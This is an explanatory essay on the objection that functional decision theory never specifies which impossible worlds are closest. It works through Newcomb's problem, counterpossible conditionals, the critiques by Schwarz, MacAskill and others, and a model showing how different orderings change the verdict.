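# The objection that functional decision theory never says which impossible worlds are closest

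## What does functional decision theory ask an agent to suppose?

Decision theory is the study of how a rational agent should choose when she is unsure of the outcome. It has long had two rival theories. Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it would cause, while evidential decision theory (EDT) judges it by how good an outcome one would expect on learning that one had performed it. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a third. Under functional decision theory (FDT), a rational agent picks the output of her decision function that would have the best results if the function gave it.

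A deterministic function cannot give any output on an input except the one it does give. An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) must therefore suppose something impossible when it considers what would happen if its decision function gave a different output, as those who proposed the theory acknowledge. Philosophers usually explain "what would happen if" by looking at the possible situations most like the actual one, but there are no possible situations in which the function gives a different output. Critics object that FDT therefore needs a rule for deciding which impossible situations are closest to the actual one, that it has no such rule, and that its recommendations depend on what the rule would be.

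### Newcomb's Problem

Much of the argument over FDT concerns a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time in such cases has already predicted her choice and left. If the predictor expected her to take only box B, the predictor put $1,000,000 in it; otherwise box B is empty. The dollar amounts stand for how much the agent values each outcome.

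| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only box B, whatever box B holds. But because the predictor is so reliable, people who take only box B nearly always leave with $1,000,000, and people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.

### How the three theories evaluate an act

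In all three theories the agent maximises expected utility. For each act *a* she imagines a scenario in which she does *a*, estimates how probable each outcome *o* is in that scenario, and adds up the values of the outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*a* ↪ *o*) × U(*o*)

Here P(*a* ↪ *o*) is the probability that *o* would occur in the scenario where she does *a*, and U(*o*) is the value of *o*. Yudkowsky and Soares say the theories disagree about the hooked arrow, that is, about how the agent should build that scenario.

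An agent who follows EDT treats her act as evidence about what is in box B. Given that she one-boxes, the box is very probably full, and given that she two-boxes, it is very probably empty. She would much rather learn that she one-boxes, so she one-boxes.

An agent who follows CDT imagines her act and its effects changing while everything else stays the same. The predictor has already either filled box B or left it empty, so nothing she does now affects what is in it. Let *p* be her probability that the box is full. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so she takes both boxes. A competent predictor can foresee this reasoning, so the agent will usually find box B empty.

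In FDT the agent imagines a change further back than her act, in the output of the decision function that produces it. She lets everything that depends on this output change with it and holds the rest fixed. To do this, she has to know what a decision function is and what depends on its output.

### The decision function and what depends on it

Yudkowsky and Soares treat an agent's deliberation as the computation of a mathematical function, her decision function, which takes her beliefs, goals and observations as inputs and returns an act. They take no stand on what a function ultimately is, but they need it to be something that, unlike a brain, can be in more than one place. Her brain computes the function, and other things may compute it too.

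Their example is two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6288 and 1048. Both display 7336. Neither display causes the other, yet anyone who reads one can be nearly sure of the other, because both depend on what the sum is. Any two calculators on Earth share a good deal of history, but the match does not require a common cause. If humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would also agree. By contrast, if a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, that match is a coincidence, and the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if the one in Paris had been green.

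Yudkowsky and Soares say that something "subjunctively depends" on a decision function's output if it would differ were that output different. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of the same kind of relation. For example, a scribe who copies the Paris calculator's display would have written a different number if the calculator had displayed one.

The relation is easiest to see when two agents are exactly alike. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin who reasons just as she does. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000; if only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. A CDT agent defects, because her choice does not cause her twin's. An FDT agent cooperates, because she reasons that the same function determines both choices, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and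 mutual defection. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a second paper on the theory, by Soares and Benjamin Levinstein, treats it as FDT's central commitment that if one copy of a function gave a different output on some input, every other copy would too.

To be right so often, Newcomb's predictor must have something like an accurate model of the agent, in its head, on paper or in a computer, though it need not be the agent's twin. The prediction then depends subjunctively on the same decision function as the act. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that this link holds with 99% reliability whichever output the agent considers.

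Suppose first that her function outputs one-boxing. She takes box B alone, and with probability 0.99 the predictor foresaw it and filled the box:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Now suppose that her function outputs two-boxing. She takes both boxes, and only with probability 0.01 did the predictor get it wrong and fill box B:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990 = $11,000

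The first figure is larger, so she one-boxes. When she imagines her function's output changing, she imagines an accurate prediction of that output changing with it. She can do this without believing that her choice retroactively puts money in the box.

EDT yields the same two figures in this problem, but EDT and FDT disagree in the smoking lesion problem. There, a lesion causes people both to love smoking and, 99% of the time, to develop a fatal cancer. Without the lesion, the risk is 1%. Smoking itself does no harm. It is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. On the standard analysis, an EDT agent refrains because smoking would be bad news about her health. An FDT agent smokes. The lesion does not model anyone's reasoning, so she gives the cancer the same probability whichever output she supposes, and smoking adds $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the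 problem badly confused and keep it for its historical importance, but it does show that the FDT supposition preserves only some of the correlations between the act and the world. In their formal statement of the theory, which correlations it preserves depends on a dependency graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables change when a given variable changes.

### Why the supposition is impossible

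A function pairs each input with exactly one output, so an operation that takes 6288 and 1048 to 3159 is not addition. A function's definition determines which output goes with each input, and what follows from a definition alone holds in every possible world. Suppose an agent's decision function is deterministic and yields one-boxing on the input she has when facing Newcomb's boxes. Then there is no possible world in which that function yields two-boxing on that input.

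To compare her options, however, she has to suppose each output in turn. One of the two suppositions is true and the other is impossible. She does not know which is which until she has deliberated, but her ignorance does not make the impossible one possible. Similarly, a child who has not yet done the sum may be unsure whether 6288 + 1048 is 7336 or 7326, but 7326 could never have been right.

An agent could possibly take both boxes even though her decision function outputs one-boxing, for instance if a cosmic ray struck her brain at the wrong moment. She would then be like a faulty calculator that displays 3159 when the sum is 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a CDT agent in effect imagines something like this, where her act changes but the reasoning behind it doesn't. They reject this way of choosing because it ignores what she knows about the predictor. An FDT agent must instead suppose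 that the function itself has a different output, which is like supposing that the sum itself has a different answer.

### "Would" conditionals and the closest worlds

The answer to "What would happen if the function gave the other output?" is a conditional of the form "if A were so, C would be so". Philosophers have a standard account of when such conditionals are true. Robert Stalnaker published one version of it in 1968, and David Lewis published another in 1973.

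*Counterfactual Conditionals* (Dohrn, 2020) gives the everyday example of a piece of butter that has never left the refrigerator. It is true that if someone had heated the butter to 150 degrees, it would have melted, and false that if someone had heated it to 150 degrees, it would not have melted. Elementary logic can't distinguish the two, because its "if" makes a conditional true whenever the first part is false. Nobody heated the butter, so both conditionals would be true.

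Stalnaker and Lewis proposed evaluating such conditionals by considering other possible worlds, meaning other complete ways things could have been. For the conditionals about the butter, we consider the worlds where someone heats it but which otherwise differ as little as possible from the actual world. In those worlds, butter's composition and the laws of physics are the same as in ours, so the butter melts. Heated butter stays solid in some other possible worlds, but those are more remote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on such conditionals makes the same point about a glass that might have fallen. People wondering whether it would have broken don't consider worlds where a wizard has made it indestructible.

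The account thus relies on a similarity ordering, which ranks worlds by how close they are to the actual world. Roughly, "if A were so, C would be so" is true when C holds at all the closest worlds where A holds. But there might be no closest world where A holds, only an endless series of closer and closer ones, so Lewis requires instead that some world where A and C both hold be closer than any world where A holds and C does not.

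Worlds can be alike in many respects, and their ordering by similarity depends on which respects count. Dohrn discusses a pair of conditionals from W. V. Quine: if Caesar had been in command in the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb; if Caesar had been in command in the Korean War, he would have used catapults. Anyone who gives weight to Caesar's ruthlessness and to the weapons familiar to commanders in Korea will accept the first, while anyone who gives weight to what Caesar himself knew about weapons will accept the second. Lewis thought that the context of a conversation settles which respects count, as far as anything does. So the instruction to go to the most similar world is incomplete until someone supplies a standard of similarity, even when every world in question is possible.

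### When the "if" part is impossible

A counterpossible is a conditional of this form whose antecedent, the "if" part, is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) uses the example of Thomas Hobbes, who believed he had squared the circle, which mathematicians later proved impossible. It seems true that if Hobbes had squared the circle, mathematicians would have been amazed, and it seems false that if he had, they would not have been amazed.

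On the Stalnaker-Lewis account, both conditionals are trivially true because there are no possible worlds in which Hobbes squares the circle. Since there are no such worlds, there is none in which mathematicians fail to be amazed, so it is true that they are amazed in all of them. By the same reasoning, it is true that they are unmoved in all of them, and so is any other consequent.

This would make the conditionals an FDT agent relies on useless for guiding her choice. Suppose she has become certain that her function outputs one-boxing. Every conditional that begins "if my function output two-boxing" is then trivially true, whatever follows, including both "box B would be full" and "box B would be empty". If she gives each of these conditionals probability 1, the expected-utility formula adds the full values of all four outcomes in the table. The sum is $2,002,000, which is twice the largest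 prize on offer and more than the $990,000 for the act her function does output. The same would happen with any other act her function did not output.

Vacuists accept that every counterpossible is true and explain away the appearance that some are false. Berto, French and colleagues (2017) defend the common-sense view that some are true and some are false. Philosophers who share this view often extend the account by adding impossible worlds, which are ways things could not be. On one modest conception, an impossible world is just a set of sentences, such as a description that matches the actual world except that it includes "6288 + 1048 = 3159". The truth condition is unchanged, but the closest worlds where A holds may now be impossible ones. If mathematicians are amazed in the closest worlds where Hobbes squares the circle, the first conditional about him is true and the second is false,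 as they seemed to be.

This step has support from outside decision theory. People often reason from assumptions that are impossible if they are false. On one common view of mathematics, at most one of two conflicting set theories is true, so at least one is necessarily false. Mathematicians can still work out what would hold if either were correct, and they accept some answers and reject others.

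If impossible worlds are allowed, the FDT agent's question can have a useful answer, but the answer depends on which of those worlds are closest. In some worlds where her function outputs two-boxing, the predictor's model of her also yields two-boxing, and box B is probably empty. In others, the output differs only in her own case, so the model still yields one-boxing and box B is probably full. Both kinds of world contain an impossibility, so some measure other than possibility must determine which is closer. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They say that perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT is how to work out, from observation and experiment, what depends subjunctively on what.

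## What exactly do Schwarz, MacAskill and other critics object to?

Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked to use a more ambitious tool than dependency graphs, an operator they call "true", which would take any mathematical sentence and revise an agent's beliefs to fit a situation in which that sentence held. The agent could then ask, for instance, how probable one famous conjecture about numbers would be if another were false. They admit that it isn't clear how to define such an operator. They assume instead that the agent already has an accurate dependency graph, and they calculate her verdict from that. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares similarly admit that a full specification of FDT would need a theory of these conditionals and of when two algorithms are similar, though they think the classic problems can be solved without one.

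The critics think this gap matters far more than that. But they don't all make the same objection, and only some of them talk about closest worlds.

### Schwarz on supposing the impossible

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and published part of his report in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In much of the post, he argues that FDT gives bad advice. In the report, he also complains that the paper explains so little about how an agent should revise her probabilities when she supposes that FDT has a certain output. As far as he knows, "we have no good models for supposing impossible propositions". He gives three reasons for doubting that anyone knows how to make such a supposition at all. He never mentions closeness or a similarity ordering.

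One example comes from proofs by contradiction. To prove that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes there is one, multiplies all the primes together, adds one, and derives a prime larger than any on her list. Along the way she makes claims about what would be true if there were a largest prime, and she requires only that they follow from her supposition. She accepts even a contradiction, which completes the proof.

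By that standard, everything would be true if a mathematical falsehood were true. Suppose an agent's decision function outputs one-boxing, and she supposes that it outputs two-boxing. Then at least one of these statements is true under her supposition: "the function outputs two-boxing" or "box B holds a million dollars". But anyone who works through the function can prove that it does not output two-boxing, so box B holds a million dollars. The same steps prove that box B is empty and, in Schwarz's example, that it contains a round square. This is the vacuist's conclusion again, and it makes the conditionals useless to the agent for the same reason as before.

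Schwarz says that FDT is doomed if supposition works as it does in these proofs. The case of rival set theories suggests that it may not work that way. But a defender of FDT who appeals to that case needs to say which deductions the agent may make. When the agent supposes that her function yields two-boxing, she has to be able to infer that the predictor's model of her also yields two-boxing, without going on to infer that her function yields one-boxing.

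### Are the revised probabilities still probabilities?

Schwarz also worries about coherence. Under the standard rules of probability, someone who is certain of some statements must be certain of everything they logically entail. He assumes that an agent stays certain of elementary arithmetic while she makes the FDT supposition, since her deliberation would be worthless if she began to wonder whether 0 = 1. But such elementary facts can entail that her supposition is false.

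The calculator example shows what goes wrong. Let the agent suppose that 6288 + 1048 is 7326. Her supposition gives that answer probability 1. The axioms of arithmetic, of which she is still certain, entail that the sum is 7336, so this answer gets probability 1 too. The two answers exclude each other, so the probability that one or the other is right should be the total of the two:

P(7326) + P(7336) = 1 + 1 = 2

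No probability can be greater than 1, so the agent's numbers are not probabilities, and she should not use them as weights in an expected-utility calculation.

Schwarz raises this partly because of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about the foundations of FDT. In 1999 the philosopher James Joyce proved a representation theorem, which derives the rule of maximising expected utility from more basic constraints on an agent's preferences and beliefs. Joyce left open how the agent should imagine the outcomes of her acts. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that FDT differs from CDT only on this point, so the theorem covers both. Schwarz answers that the theorem assumes that supposition preserves coherence, and that an agent who supposes an act performs it in the situation she imagines. The second assumption can fail in FDT. For example, a blackmailer who is good at predicting people has already made his threat,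 and his victim considers refusing to pay. If she supposes that FDT recommends refusal, she imagines a situation in which he probably never threatened her, so she does not refuse in it.

If Schwarz is right, FDT's defenders lose an argument for their version of expected utility. They can still calculate it, because a dependency graph has a limited number of variables, and setting one and recomputing those that depend on it leaves ordinary probabilities over the rest. The agent avoids the contradiction by leaving out of her graph any arithmetic that would refute her supposition, but whoever draws the graph then decides what she may leave out.

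The philosopher William MacAskill repeated the coherence worry in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Abram Demski, who defends FDT, replied in comments on MacAskill's draft that logical induction largely answers it. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that a reasoner has not yet proved or refuted. These probabilities have many of the virtues of ordinary ones, but they do not require the reasoner to be certain of everything that follows from what she knows. She can be sure of the axioms of arithmetic and unsure of a long sum, so she can't automatically move from the axioms to P(7336) = 1.

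Demski does not think logical induction gives FDT the conditionals it needs. So far, he writes, it has produced only an evidential conditional, which gives the probability that box B is full upon learning that the function outputs one-boxing. An agent who uses this conditional acts as FDT recommends in some problems but not in general. Demski says the remaining difficulty is so serious that it would seem damning if another approach could avoid it, but he doubts that one can.

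Alexander Kocurek, a philosopher who himself favours CDT, defends the coherence of such suppositions in another way. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), he treats supposing something impossible as reinterpreting the words that state it. He distinguishes the logical words a theorist uses to state the rules of probability from those an agent uses in her own thinking. Inside an impossible supposition, the agent's "not" may differ in meaning from the theorist's. She can then give probability 1 both to a statement and to what she calls its negation without breaking the rules, which concern negation in the theorist's sense. The number of possible reinterpretations is vast, and Kocurek acknowledges that people consider only a few reasonable ones. So his account can make the supposition coherent, as Demski's does, but it does not yet settle what the agent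 should conclude from it about box B.

### Supposing that a rule is different

The last of Schwarz's three worries would remain even if a decision function's output were contingent. He says that we understand fairly well how to suppose that a particular event happened at a particular time. To suppose that someone missed this morning's train, we can leave history unchanged up to this morning, change that one event, and work forwards. The claim "FDT outputs two-boxing in Newcomb's problem" has no date or place. If it were true, any agent who ever followed FDT in that problem would have taken both boxes, and there is no obvious moment at which to begin the change.

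The same difficulty comes up with generalisations that could have been true. If human beings had always slept only four hours a night, would they have evolved differently, or would they be the same creatures but tired? The answer depends on how far back we go and how much else we change. For FDT, Schwarz asks whether an agent who supposes that the theory recommends something else in one decision problem may hold fixed what it recommends in a second.

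### MacAskill's "promissory note"

MacAskill wrote his critique as a quick attempt to understand why many people in the online rationalist community take FDT seriously while academic decision theorists do not. The talk of closeness comes from him. He describes the agent as considering "the closest (logically impossible) world" in which her algorithm gives a different output.

MacAskill raises the charge of incompleteness when discussing predictors who foresee an agent's choice without using anything like a copy of her reasoning. FDT seems to recommend two-boxing against them. A defender could say that their predictions still depend subjunctively on her choice, but MacAskill answers that nobody can assess this without an account of that dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call the missing account an open problem, but MacAskill thinks the problem is more serious. He calls FDT "not a new decision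 theory so much as a promissory note" because, without the account, nothing definite follows from it even in the examples that are supposed to motivate it.

The objection that functional decision theory never specifies which impossible worlds are closest is too strong for the prisoner's dilemma against an exact twin, where Soares and Levinstein's stipulation about copies determines the verdict. The objection is more plausible for Newcomb's problem, where the predictor's model of the agent may resemble her only roughly.

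MacAskill then argues that the most plausible way of filling the gap would not help. He tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so he can't change the sum and leave everything else alone. Either mathematics as a whole is radically different there, or every mathematical statement is true, since one falsehood leads to a contradiction, from which everything follows. In both cases the laws of nature are nothing like ours. He ends up imagining a world with no atoms or electrons and nothing of value in it, and he says the same happens when he imagines FDT having an output it doesn't have.

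He does not work out what an agent who deliberated this way would do. If her function in fact outputs one-boxing, she associates one-boxing with an expected $990,000 and two-boxing with the absence of all matter, so she one-boxes. If it in fact outputs two-boxing, she associates two-boxing with an expected $11,000 and one-boxing with the absence of all matter, so she two-boxes. The comparison favors whichever option her function outputs, so it can't guide her.

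The argument depends on what MacAskill counts as close. He gives great weight to preserving the actual connections between mathematics and physics, so changing one sum affects everything else. Someone else might count as closest a world that differs from ours only in that sum. Such a world contains a contradiction, or at least an incoherent arithmetic, but the earlier description of impossible worlds allows for that.

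Yudkowsky and Soares can't simply adopt this second standard. They want the agent to imagine a different output while otherwise respecting logical, mathematical and causal constraints. They also say that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, we should expect elliptic curves, which play a central part in its proof, to have different properties. So they want a change in one mathematical fact to spread to some others, including the output of the predictor's model, but to stop well before it reaches the electrons. MacAskill's argument shows that they can't take for granted that some standard of closeness has this result, though it doesn't prove that none does.

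MacAskill allows that, with very major work, someone might develop a version of FDT that overcomes these problems. He would still reject it, because he thinks any version will sometimes require an agent to take an option she knows for certain to be worse.

### The 2026 essay

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes this objection most forcefully, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). Schwarz and MacAskill mostly ask what would be true if one mathematical fact were different. The blogger stresses that Newcomb's problem involves at least two. A reliable predictor presumably runs an algorithm that differs from the agent's but usually gives the same answer, and its output is also mathematically necessary. So the agent has to ask whether one necessary truth would have been different if another had been, and the blogger thinks there is plainly no fact about that. A footnote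 makes an exception for algorithms whose outputs are perfectly correlated.

An obvious repair is to use the fact that the agent doesn't yet know her function's output. She could ask what she would expect to find in box B if she learned that her function outputs one-boxing, and then ask the same about two-boxing. The blogger objects that this turns FDT into a form of EDT that evaluates acts from the standpoint of an agent who has not yet observed anything. Suppose that people with a certain gene tend to two-box, and that the predictor looks only at the gene. Learning that her function outputs one-boxing would be evidence that she lacks the gene, so the repaired theory recommends one-boxing. But FDT's defenders want her to treat the gene like the lesion in the smoking lesion problem and take both boxes. Demski's conditionals from logical induction are also evidential, so they seem open to the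 same objection.

One could narrow the repair so that the agent considers only what she can infer from her output about the outputs of other algorithms. A lesion is not an algorithm, so she could smoke. But the blogger changes the story so that an algorithm checks whether she has the lesion and, if she does, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her output is then evidence about that algorithm's output, and the narrowed theory recommends that she not smoke.

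The blogger concludes that FDT needs a measure of how similar two algorithms are. The measure must ignore irrelevant features, such as whether two agents make similar jokes, and it can't just be the correlation between their decisions. The blogger argues that the candidates so far have failed and that none stands out as correct, but doesn't prove that such a measure is impossible. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), a reply from the following month, gives up on an abstract measure and counts two algorithms as equivalent if someone can construct the equivalence.

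A version of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum adds a case with two predictors that always agree. One checks for a gene that matches people's choices 99.9% of the time. The other simulates each person, also with 99.9% accuracy, and is wrong about exactly the people for whom the gene is misleading. The blogger takes FDT to recommend two-boxing against the predictor who checks genes and one-boxing against the one who runs simulations, and finds this very implausible, since both would always put the same money in the boxes. A defender could deny that the verdicts differ. If the simulation matches the gene even for people who choose against their genes, perhaps it does not depend on their decision functions, and an FDT agent should take both boxes each time. But the blogger thinks that questions of this sort, about whether a prediction depends on someone's decision function, have no answer.

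### Three claims about the ordering

In terms of impossible worlds, the critics' arguments involve three different claims, and a reply to one may do nothing about the others.

The most modest claim is that nobody has given an ordering of impossible worlds by closeness. MacAskill's "promissory note" charge needs only this, and so does Schwarz's complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares leave out the details. Yudkowsky and Soares concede the point and use a dependency graph in place of an ordering. But the graph only records that the prediction changes with the agent's output and the cancer does not. The critics want to know why a different graph would be wrong. A full answer would be an ordering, or another general rule that determines the right graph. A partial answer may be enough in particular cases. If every serious candidate rule implies that exact copies change together, an agent who faces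 her exact twin can choose without knowing which rule is correct.

MacAskill's arithmetic argument depends on a stronger claim, that there is a natural ordering of impossible worlds and that it gives the wrong verdicts. Schwarz's point about proofs by contradiction is similar, although it concerns what one may deduce rather than which worlds are close. To answer a claim of this kind, a defender of functional decision theory has to produce an ordering with better verdicts and either show that it is at least as natural as MacAskill's or explain why an agent should use a less natural one to make decisions.

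MacAskill can consistently hold that FDT has no verdicts as it stands and would have the wrong ones if someone completed it in the likeliest way. The two criticisms may look contradictory because a theory with a natural ordering of impossible worlds has definite verdicts, even if they are bad. The blogger's title, which calls the theory both "not even wrong" and "wrong", needs a similar reading.

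The essay's argument that no measure of similarity is privileged suggests the most damaging claim, which is that several orderings are equally good but disagree. For example, the predictor's algorithm changes along with the agent's on one ordering but not on another. A defender can't answer the objection just by picking an ordering, because a critic can pick a different one. She must either justify her choice without relying on the verdict she hopes to reach or show that the good candidates agree about the problem at hand. Kocurek accepts that there is arguably no universal similarity ordering, but he does not conclude that FDT is empty. He suggests developing orderings for specific applications, and perhaps letting artificial agents learn which ones work best in typical situations.

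Schwarz's other two worries do not fall clearly under any of these claims. An ordering could help with his worry about general rules, since it would determine how much else changes when a rule changes. It would not by itself resolve his worry about coherence, because if the closest world is one where 6288 + 1048 is both 7326 and 7336, the agent's probabilities for those two answers still add up to 2.

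## How does the choice of ordering change the verdict?

A small model illustrates how much the verdict depends on the ordering. It comes from neither side of the debate, although Yudkowsky and Soares reach some of the same figures.

An agent faces Newcomb's Problem with the usual 99% reliable predictor. Her decision function in fact outputs one-boxing, so box B is full with probability 0.99. When a supposition is true, the closest world where it holds is the actual one, so one-boxing is worth $990,000 on all the orderings below.

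The supposition that her function outputs two-boxing is impossible, so what follows from it depends on which impossible worlds are closest. Let *q* be the probability that box B is full in those worlds. An agent who takes both boxes gets $1,000 for certain and a further $1,000,000 if box B is full:

EU(two-boxing) = $1,000 + *q* × $1,000,000

Two-boxing comes out better than one-boxing if *q* is above 0.989, and worse if it is below.

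### Four orderings

Suppose the closest worlds are those that differ from ours in the fewest particular facts. The predictor has already made a prediction and either filled box B or left it empty, and these facts stay as they are. Under this fixed-prediction ordering, *q* stays at 0.99, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 + $990,000 = $991,000. That is $1,000 more than one-boxing, the same difference a CDT agent would calculate.

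On the lockstep ordering, all instances of the decision function change together, and the predictor's model of the agent counts as an instance. If her function outputs two-boxing, the model almost certainly does too, and *q* falls to 0.01. Two-boxing is then worth $11,000, which is $979,000 less than one-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares draw their dependency graph to give this result.

The collapse ordering comes from MacAskill's argument that physics relies on arithmetic. In the closest worlds where the function outputs two-boxing, there are no atoms, and so no boxes or money. Let *v* be the value of such a world. The agent would presumably rather get no money than have no world at all, so *v* is below $0. One-boxing again has the higher value, $990,000 compared with *v*.

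As we saw, such worlds favor whatever the agent does anyway. If her function in fact outputs two-boxing, box B is full with probability 0.01, so the expected payoff is $11,000 for two-boxing and *v* for one-boxing. The verdict therefore flips to two-boxing for any *v* below $11,000.

The last view, which we can call explosion, is that everything follows from an impossible supposition. Supposing that the function outputs two-boxing then makes it certain that box B is full and also certain that it is empty. An expected utility is an average, so its weights have to add up to 1, and these don't. Adding up the outcomes anyway gives the $2,002,000 mentioned earlier, but that figure is arbitrary because it depends on how we divide the outcomes. Suppose we split the outcome in which she takes both boxes and finds box B full into two, according to whether a coin in the next room lands heads or tails.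 Both versions are certain under the supposition, so the total rises by $1,001,000 to $3,003,000, although her prospects are the same.

| Ordering | Agent who in fact one-boxes | Agent who in fact two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-prediction | One-boxing $990,000, two-boxing $991,000: two-box | One-boxing $10,000, two-boxing $11,000: two-box |
| Lockstep | One-boxing $990,000, two-boxing $11,000: one-box | One-boxing $990,000, two-boxing $11,000: one-box |
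| Collapse | One-boxing $990,000, two-boxing *v*: one-box | One-boxing *v*, two-boxing $11,000: two-box |
| Explosion | Two-boxing has no expected utility | One-boxing has no expected utility |

The fixed-prediction and lockstep orderings each give one verdict, whatever the agent actually does. Someone who reliably followed FDT would take both boxes under the fixed-prediction ordering and one box under the lockstep ordering. Under the collapse ordering, one-boxers and two-boxers both follow the theory perfectly.

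An agent might not know whether the lockstep or the fixed-prediction ordering is right. One-boxing gains her $979,000 if it is lockstep and costs her $1,000 if it is fixed-prediction. Weighing the two by their probabilities, she should one-box when she gives the lockstep ordering more than about a one in a thousand chance of being right. With these prizes, FDT's defenders would not need to prove that their ordering is correct, but the threshold changes with the prizes. In the version of the problem that Bentham's Bulldog uses, the opaque box holds $2,000 or nothing and the other box $1,000, so with the same predictor she would need to think the lockstep ordering slightly more likely than not. Assigning these probabilities also assumes that there is a fact about which ordering is right, and the blogger denies that there is.

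### If nothing constrains the ordering

The verdict can vary far more than these four cases suggest. In *On Counterpossibles*, Bjerring describes and then criticises the standard way of constructing impossible worlds. Under this construction, any set of sentences that includes, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation is a world, possible if the set is consistent and impossible if it is not. So for any act that an agent's function does not output, and any outcome, there is a world where the function outputs that act and the agent gets that outcome.

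Let *a* be the act her function actually outputs, and let *u* be its expected utility. The only assumption is that some outcomes are worth more than *u* and some less.

- To make some other act *b* the best, choose an ordering on which the closest world where the function outputs *b* gives her an outcome worth more than *u*. For each remaining act, let the closest world give her an outcome worth less than *u*.
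- To make *a* itself the best, let the closest world for every other act give her an outcome worth less than *u*.

If nothing constrains the ordering, functional decision theory can recommend any act. In Newcomb's Problem, we can get either verdict without changing the payoffs, because two-boxing pays either $1,000 or $1,001,000, and the $990,000 for one-boxing lies between them. In a choice between $1 and $100, recommending the $1 would require a stranger world, such as one where the $1 bill is worth a fortune, but the construction includes such worlds.

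Requiring every possible world to be closer than any impossible one would not help, because the function outputs *b* in no possible world. The proof also doesn't count against impossible worlds in particular, since possible worlds need a constrained ordering too. Without one, the closest world where someone heats the butter might be one where it freezes. The proof shows that FDT gets its verdicts from constraints on the ordering, so its defenders have to say what those constraints are and why an agent should accept them.

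Yudkowsky and Soares do say that when an FDT agent imagines a different output, she is to imagine changes in "all and only those things that subjunctively depend" on it. This constraint does not exclude the fixed-prediction ordering, which leaves the prediction alone, or the collapse ordering, which does away with the electrons, though it seems to. What subjunctively depends on the output is whatever would differ if the output did, and the ordering determines what would differ. On the fixed-prediction ordering, the prediction would not differ, so it does not depend on the output, and an agent who leaves it alone has obeyed the constraint. On the collapse ordering, the electrons do depend on the output, so she obeys by removing them. A defender needs some other reason to exclude either ordering.

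### The case against explosion

Explosion is the easiest of the four to reject on independent grounds. A defender can require that an agent's impossible suppositions leave some things false. Daniel Nolan's *Impossible Worlds: A Modest Approach* (1997) supports this with an example unrelated to Newcomb's Problem. Nolan believes that Leibniz's and Spinoza's accounts of reality are both necessarily false, but he says a historian of philosophy would be absurd not to admit that different things are true according to each. If everything followed from an impossibility, then if Leibniz had been right, Spinoza would have been right too.

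Schwarz used proofs by contradiction to motivate explosion, but Nolan does not rely on them. A mathematician who supposes that there is a largest prime does not conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Nolan explains this by pointing out that a useful proof has to proceed by obviously valid steps, and the step to green cheese is not obvious even if it is valid. This explanation is simpler than saying that she treats only some consequences of her supposition as genuine. So Nolan can accept what Schwarz says about these proofs and still deny that all reasoning about the impossible works in the same way.

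The blog post *Contaminated Worlds Theory* tries instead to use explosion. If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, then anything can be proved from the supposition that it recommends two-boxing, but not from the supposition that it recommends one-boxing. An agent who could detect and discard the worlds where everything is provable would be left with only the act that FDT in fact recommends. The post presents this as speculation and mentions some technical obstacles, including limits on what a formal system can prove about its own consistency. Even if these were overcome, the method would have the same fault as the collapse ordering, because an agent could use it to learn what her function outputs but not whether another output would have been better. If her function outputs two-boxing, discarding these worlds would leave two-boxing.

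### The case against collapse

To exclude the collapse ordering, a defender of FDT has to insist that the laws of nature, and most of arithmetic, stay the same when the agent supposes a different output. One reason to insist on this is that the collapse ordering gives the wrong verdict in undisputed cases. Suppose an agent chooses between a $1 bill and a $100 bill, with no predictor involved. If her function in fact outputs taking the $1, then under the collapse ordering she compares getting $1 with a world that has no matter, and FDT recommends taking the $1. Every serious decision theory should recommend taking the $100. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar objection to EDT. An EDT agent who is certain that she will take the $1 can't consider taking the $100, so she takes the $1.

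The results are even stranger when all the options are bad. Suppose she must choose between ten years of torture and twenty, and would prefer that nothing existed to either. If her function in fact outputs ten years, then under the collapse ordering, she compares ten years of torture with nothing existing, and the verdict is twenty. If her function outputs twenty, the verdict is ten, so she goes against the theory whatever she does.

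These cases give a defender of FDT a reason to reject the collapse ordering without assuming that one-boxing is right. But MacAskill could agree that the ordering leads to bad advice and still think it correctly describes what would be true if arithmetic were different. He objects that FDT requires the agent to rely on such worlds at all.

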